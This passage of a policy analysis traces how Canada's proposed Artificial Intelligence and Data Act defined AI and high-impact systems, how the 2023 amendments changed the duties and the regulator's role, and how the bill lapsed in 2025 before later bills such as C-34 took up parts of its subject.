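The list of techniques resembled the EU proposal of 2021, which defined AI as software built with methods listed in an annex. The EU was already moving away from this approach, so a Canadian definition that matched the EU's draft in 2022 would soon have differed from it. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers...* reported that a July 2022 compromise text among member states kept the basic concepts of the OECD definition but narrowed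 it to machine learning and knowledge-based systems. The law firm Burges Salmon described a European Parliament committee's proposal to delete the reference to listed techniques.

In October 2023 the Canadian minister proposed a new definition, meant to follow the OECD's. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright presented it as the OECD's own wording, but Alexander Jarvie, a technology lawyer at Davies Ward Phillips & Vineberg, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 9 November that the text still differed from the OECD's and introduced the word "inference" in a "suboptimal" way. He noted that the final wording was not yet available and urged members to survey existing definitions before voting on the bill clause by clause.

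The OECD had changed its own definition the day before, according to CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*. The new version also used the idea of inference, which weakens part of Jarvie's criticism. The minister's formal amendments followed on 28 November, and the comparison by Austin and colleagues shows how they would have changed the bill. Set beside the OECD's new text, the two Canadian versions look like this:

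| Element | Bill, June 2022 | Minister's text, November 2023 | OECD, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Data related to human activities | Not mentioned | Whatever input the system receives |
| Method | Three named techniques "or another technique" | Makes inferences using a model | Infers how to generate outputs |
| Objectives | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Explicit or implicit |
| Output | Content, decisions, recommendations or predictions | Output, including predictions, recommendations or decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments |
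| Autonomy | At least partly autonomous | Not mentioned | Varies, as does the ability to adapt after deployment |

The rewording removed the list of techniques and the limit on data, the two features that had set the bill's definition furthest apart from the OECD's. The turbine program would have come within the Act. But Jarvie's main point still applied to the formal text, which did not mention objectives, autonomy or influence on an environment. Without these limits, the definition was arguably broader than the OECD's, and a simple statistical forecast might have met it. Jarvie had already warned that the original definition risked being too broad. The EU's final Act adopted wording very close to the OECD's new text, so by 2024 a common definition existed and Canada's proposal only approximated it.

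### How the foreign frameworks changed

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties due to apply in stages (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). If AIDA had received Royal Assent at the end of 2023, Canadian officials would have been writing its regulations from mid-2024 to mid-2025, with the final EU text available. This supports ISED's argument for putting the details in regulations, which could have followed European changes that the bill's drafters could not foresee.

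Matching the EU's dates would have been harder. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them less than a week beforehand. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the change, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, links the 2027 date to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. On ISED's timetable, a Canadian firm with a hiring system would have faced binding duties in 2025, about two years or more before its European competitors.

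The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the change, also altered the substance of the Act. It allows the European Commission to limit the Act's requirements for certain products where other EU law already gives equivalent protection. ISED had included a similar consideration among its factors for high-impact status. The regulation also bans AI systems that make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. None of ISED's four types of system clearly covered these.

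The American framework is also changing, though it remains voluntary. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing the last of these could affect the guidance on fairness, the part of the framework closest to AIDA's rules on biased output, although NIST could still ask companies to test for bias in a revised text. NIST has issued supplementary guidance on generative AI and begun work on a version for critical infrastructure, but in August 2026 it was still revising the framework itself.

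## April 2023 to December 2026: criticism, amendments and the end of the bill

Bill C-27 went to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) in April 2023. The companion document had left two main objections to AIDA unresolved. The first was that the government was asking Parliament to pass a law whose content it had described only in a document without legal force. The second was that the government wanted the department that promotes Canada's AI industry to police it as well.

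### The objection to leaving the law to regulations

To explain the first objection, Sookman imagined a government replacing the Income Tax Act with a short statute that let a minister decide later who pays tax, what counts as income and which deductions to allow. The tax agency could fine people, who would have no right of appeal to the courts. Sookman thought it obvious that an "Income Tax Companion Document" describing the general aims would not make such a law acceptable.

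The comparison is a little unfair, since the bill itself defined three crimes and capped the fines that courts could impose, but it fits the duties on high-impact systems well. ISED's best argument for regulations is that they are easy to update. That is a good reason to let the cabinet revise a list of regulated systems, but not to deny Parliament a vote on the first list.

The document also had supporters. In *Canada's Clarification of the Proposed AI and Data Act*, a statement issued the same week, the Responsible AI Institute welcomed its emphasis on standards and certification, its plans to consult and its gradual approach to enforcement. The institute expected the explanation of penalties to ease many concerns. It runs a certification programme, so it had an interest in a law that gave certificates a role. The law firm Fasken, in its bulletin *A Roadmap for AI Regulation in Canada*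 (2023), judged the two-year timetable proportionate to the work involved, but noted that much of AIDA's core had "yet to be written".

As part of the government's reply, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee a list in November 2023 of 314 meetings that his office and department held on Bill C-27 and related privacy and AI issues. All of them took place after the government introduced the bill, so they could shape amendments but not the original design. The list includes more than a dozen meetings with Microsoft but only two with the Canadian Human Rights Commission, although the bill's definition of biased output relied on the Canadian Human Rights Act.

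### Seven classes of high-impact use

Champagne's more substantial reply was to put the definition of a high-impact system into the bill. On 26 September 2023 he told the committee that the government was considering amendments. Two days later the committee passed a motion requiring him to provide details, according to Gowling WLG's *Details on proposed amendments*. He sent an overview on 3 October and the full text of the AIDA amendments on 28 November. *Innovation, Science and Industry Minister Champagne Summarizes Proposed Changes to Bill C-27*, by the law firm DWW, describes the overview.

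Under the October plan, a system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell within a listed class, according to Bennett Jones' *Minister of Innovation Science and Industry of Canada Releases Proposed Amendments*. The November letter from the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry set out the legal wording of seven classes. They compare with the companion document's four types of system as follows:

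| Class of use, November 2023 | Related type, March 2023 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employment decisions, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal | Screening systems | Covers the whole working relationship, not only access to a job |
| 2. Decisions on whether to provide a service to someone, its type or cost, and who gets priority | Screening systems | Adds price and priority |
| 3. Using biometric information to identify people, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind | Biometric systems | Exempts identity checks that people consent to; does not mention other personal characteristics |
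| 4. Moderating content on online communications platforms, or deciding how prominently to show it | Systems that influence behaviour at scale | Adds moderation; limited to platforms such as search engines and social media |
| 5. Health care and emergency services | Systems critical to health and safety | Keeps medical triage; leaves out medical devices and autonomous driving |
| 6. Decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals in their proceedings | None | New |
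| 7. Helping police and other peace officers carry out their law enforcement duties | None | New |

The loan-scoring company that could not tell from the 2022 bill whether AIDA's main duties applied to it would now have known that they did, because its product fell within the second class.

Champagne left out autonomous driving, one of ISED's examples in March, without explaining why. The most likely reason is that vehicles were already regulated. He left out medical devices for a similar reason, because Health Canada already assesses them before sale.

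The classes for courts and policing were partly a response to complaints that AIDA left out the public sector. The Act still would not have bound government institutions. Its duties would have fallen on private companies that supplied or ran the systems, such as the maker of a tool that predicts reoffending.

The cabinet could have added, changed or removed classes by regulation. Champagne compared this to existing laws on hazardous products and the transport of dangerous goods. The cabinet would first have had to consider:

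- the risk of adverse impacts on individuals, society and the economy
- how severe and extensive those impacts would be
- the social and economic circumstances of the people affected
- whether another law already regulated the use adequately

These factors resemble the companion document's, with more weight on society as a whole. But the cabinet only had to consider them, so, as Sookman pointed out, it could still have listed a use that another law regulated adequately.

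Critics also thought the classes too broad. In *Government proposals to amend AIDA*, Sookman (2023) had already objected to the October version because it set no threshold of risk. An industry letter to the committee, in Canada Commons' *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024), criticised the word "services". Read literally, the second class would cover a restaurant app that uses AI to sort its waiting list.

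Champagne gave an assurance in his explanatory notes that a low-risk use within a class would need little mitigation. Sookman observed that these notes had no legal effect either. The amendments required firms to consider risk and the size of the business when writing their internal policies, and the regulator to consider the nature and size of businesses, but they did not exempt low-risk uses from the classes.

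### New duties for suppliers and operators

The amendments also dropped the companion document's four regulated activities. Duties would have applied only once someone put a system or model on the market or into use, so a company could have designed and tested a system without demonstrating compliance. The amendments gave each role its own list of duties, which divided responsibility much more clearly than the original bill had.

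In ISED's example from March, Firm A sold a high-impact system and Firm B operated it. Under the November text, Firm A would have had to assess foreseeable uses, test its safeguards, ensure that the system worked reliably and write an operating manual. Firm B would have had to supervise the system, collect feedback from users and publish a description of how it used the system. If Firm B found that the system had caused serious harm, or that the safeguards against such harm did not work, it would have had to report to the AI and Data Commissioner and stop using the system until it had fixed the problem.

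General-purpose systems received a set of duties of their own. In March ISED had left it unclear whether these systems counted as high-impact; under the amendments a system could belong to both categories. Before releasing a general-purpose system for the first time, a company would have had to:

- establish measures for the data used to develop it
- assess the adverse impacts of foreseeable uses, take measures against harm and biased output, and test those measures
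- build in features that allow human oversight
- prepare a plain-language description of its capabilities, limitations and risks
- make best efforts to ensure that the public can identify its output as AI-generated, if necessary with free software
- have a qualified third party assess whether it had met these requirements

Champagne chose a "best efforts" standard for identifying AI output because techniques such as watermarking were still immature. It is more surprising that the maker of a general chatbot would have needed a third-party assessment before release, since the duties for high-impact systems, such as those used in hiring, included nothing equivalent.

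A further rule would have covered AI systems in every category. If people could reasonably mistake a system for a human, its operator would have had to ensure that it promptly told them they were communicating with AI.

Sookman objected that the definition of a general-purpose system covered any system designed for many fields and purposes, even if it posed little risk. The EU planned to reserve its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with systemic risks, initially those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Canadian text had no such threshold, so a small company's all-purpose writing assistant would have had the same duties as the most powerful models, unless the regulations distinguished between them.

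### The change for models published alone

The companion document had stated that publishing a model alone would not subject researchers to the duties of making a system available. Fasken had told its readers that open-source software might fall outside AIDA.

The November amendments departed from that assurance. Anyone who commercially supplied a machine-learning model for incorporation into a high-impact system would have had to establish measures on the data used to develop the model and on the risk of biased output. The supplier would also have had to keep records and provide a "model card" describing the model, with contents specified by regulation. The amendments did not exempt open-source models.

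Sookman warned that this would burden researchers, data scientists and open-source developers, and that the government was regulating a technology instead of its uses. But the text applied only to models supplied for high-impact systems in the course of international or interprovincial trade. The university researcher in ISED's example, whose work was not commercial, could still have argued that the duties did not apply.

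If Firm A had built a high-impact system on the researcher's model, it would still have had to ensure that the model met the new standards, even if nobody had sold the model separately. The firm would have needed information about the training data, which the researcher might have had no duty to provide. A cautious firm could therefore have avoided poorly documented open models.

### The department as promoter and regulator

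The second main objection was to ISED's role. Sookman noted that one department would make policy, write rules, investigate companies and order them to stop using systems, and called the result an "ISED AI regulatory fiefdom". He also doubted that the department had the necessary expertise. Civil society groups objected to ISED both promoting AI and enforcing the rules on it in joint letters to the government, including one in April 2024.

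ISED's reply in the companion document was that policy and enforcement had to work closely together in the early years. In November 2023 Champagne acknowledged the concern about a conflict of interest with the department's economic priorities, and proposed a stronger Commissioner. The Commissioner, not the minister, would have been able to:

- demand a company's internal accountability policies and its assessment of whether its system was high-impact
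- audit a company on reasonable grounds, enter its premises, copy data and test its systems
- share information with other regulators, such as the Privacy Commissioner and the Canadian Human Rights Commission
- publish an annual report on enforcement

The minister could have asked for an audit, but the Commissioner would have had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds for one. This would have given companies some protection against politically motivated investigations.

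The minister would still have issued the orders to correct a breach or shut down a system. The Commissioner would have stayed within ISED, and the minister would have exercised the Commissioner's powers if nobody had been designated. Sookman concluded that the amendments did nothing to make the Commissioner independent. He overlooked the Commissioner's duty to refuse unfounded audits, but the Commissioner would still have worked in the minister's department.

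Sookman preferred a "hub and spoke" model, in which existing regulators such as Health Canada and the Canadian Human Rights Commission would gain the expertise and powers to deal with AI in their own fields. The amendments would have let the Commissioner assist those regulators but would not have given them new powers over AI.

The complaint about delegated power also remained, though it was weaker. Parliament would now have voted on which uses were high-impact and on an outline of the duties. But most duties had to be met "in accordance with the regulations", so a hiring company would have known it had to test its system for bias without knowing what test would be enough. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted the bill to refer explicitly to international standards, which would have given companies at least some of that detail.

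### How the bill died

Champagne released the amendments late in the committee's work, after many witnesses, including Sookman, had testified about AIDA. In a document on Canada Commons, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce complained that only five hearings would follow the changes.

The committee then began clause-by-clause study, in which members vote on each provision and proposed amendment. It started with the privacy part of the bill and stalled there. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, a senior ISED official reminded members at this stage that they would consider AIDA's schedules later, but they never did.

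On 6 January 2025 the Governor General prorogued Parliament at the request of Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session, and government bills that have not passed lapse with it, so Bill C-27 died that day. Some accounts wrongly attribute its death to the dissolution of Parliament on 23 March 2025, ahead of a general election.

Champagne had warned the committee that failing to act would leave AI systems "unregulated in Canada for many more years". That overstated the gap, because the human rights, privacy and product safety laws ISED had listed in the companion document still applied. But the original bill, the seven classes and the new duties had no legal effect.

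### Canadian policy in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney's government presented an AI strategy, an online safety bill and a privacy bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). The privacy bill returned to the subject of the first part of Bill C-27, this time separately from the rules on chatbots.

Those rules are in the online safety bill, Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June, according to Ridder's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). The bill would require companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly". *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (The Canadian Press, 2026) lists measures to reduce the risk of harmful content and protocols for responding to conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence.

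The duty to reduce harmful content closely resembles what ISED had expected of general-purpose systems in March 2023, although the companion document did not mention crisis protocols. Bill C-34 also covers social media, where ISED had worried about systems that influence behaviour at scale. In response to the 2023 amendments, Sookman had argued that Parliament should deal with online content in a separate law, and the government has now taken that approach.

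The chatbot duties depend on the type of product, whereas AIDA's duties would have depended mainly on whether a system had a high-impact use. The chatbot duties therefore do not replace the protection AIDA would have provided against hidden bias in hiring or lending. They do not cover software that ranks job applicants, because it is not a chatbot, even if it affects people more than many chatbots do.

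The proposed regulator also differs from AIDA's, which would have been an official inside the industry department. The bill's full title, given in the Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026), indicates that a separate Act would establish a Digital Safety Commission of Canada. The digital rights group OpenMedia still asked for more independence when it testified on the bill, according to Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*. Collins's *MPs eager to move forward on C-34* (2026) reports that Conservative MP Rachael Thomas has questioned how much authority the commission would have.

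The government has again left much of the detail for later. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, counts dozens of key issues that Bill C-34 leaves to regulations. One MP defended this by claiming that a bill addressing all of them would run to 1,500 pages. Geist finds that implausible, and the length of such a bill would not be a reason to leave out the most important issues. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada called the bill an important first step but told The Canadian Press that its effectiveness would depend on the details.

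Bill C-34 was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons heritage committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of 16 November. Marc Miller, the minister of culture and identity, defended the bill before the committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicted changes to it.
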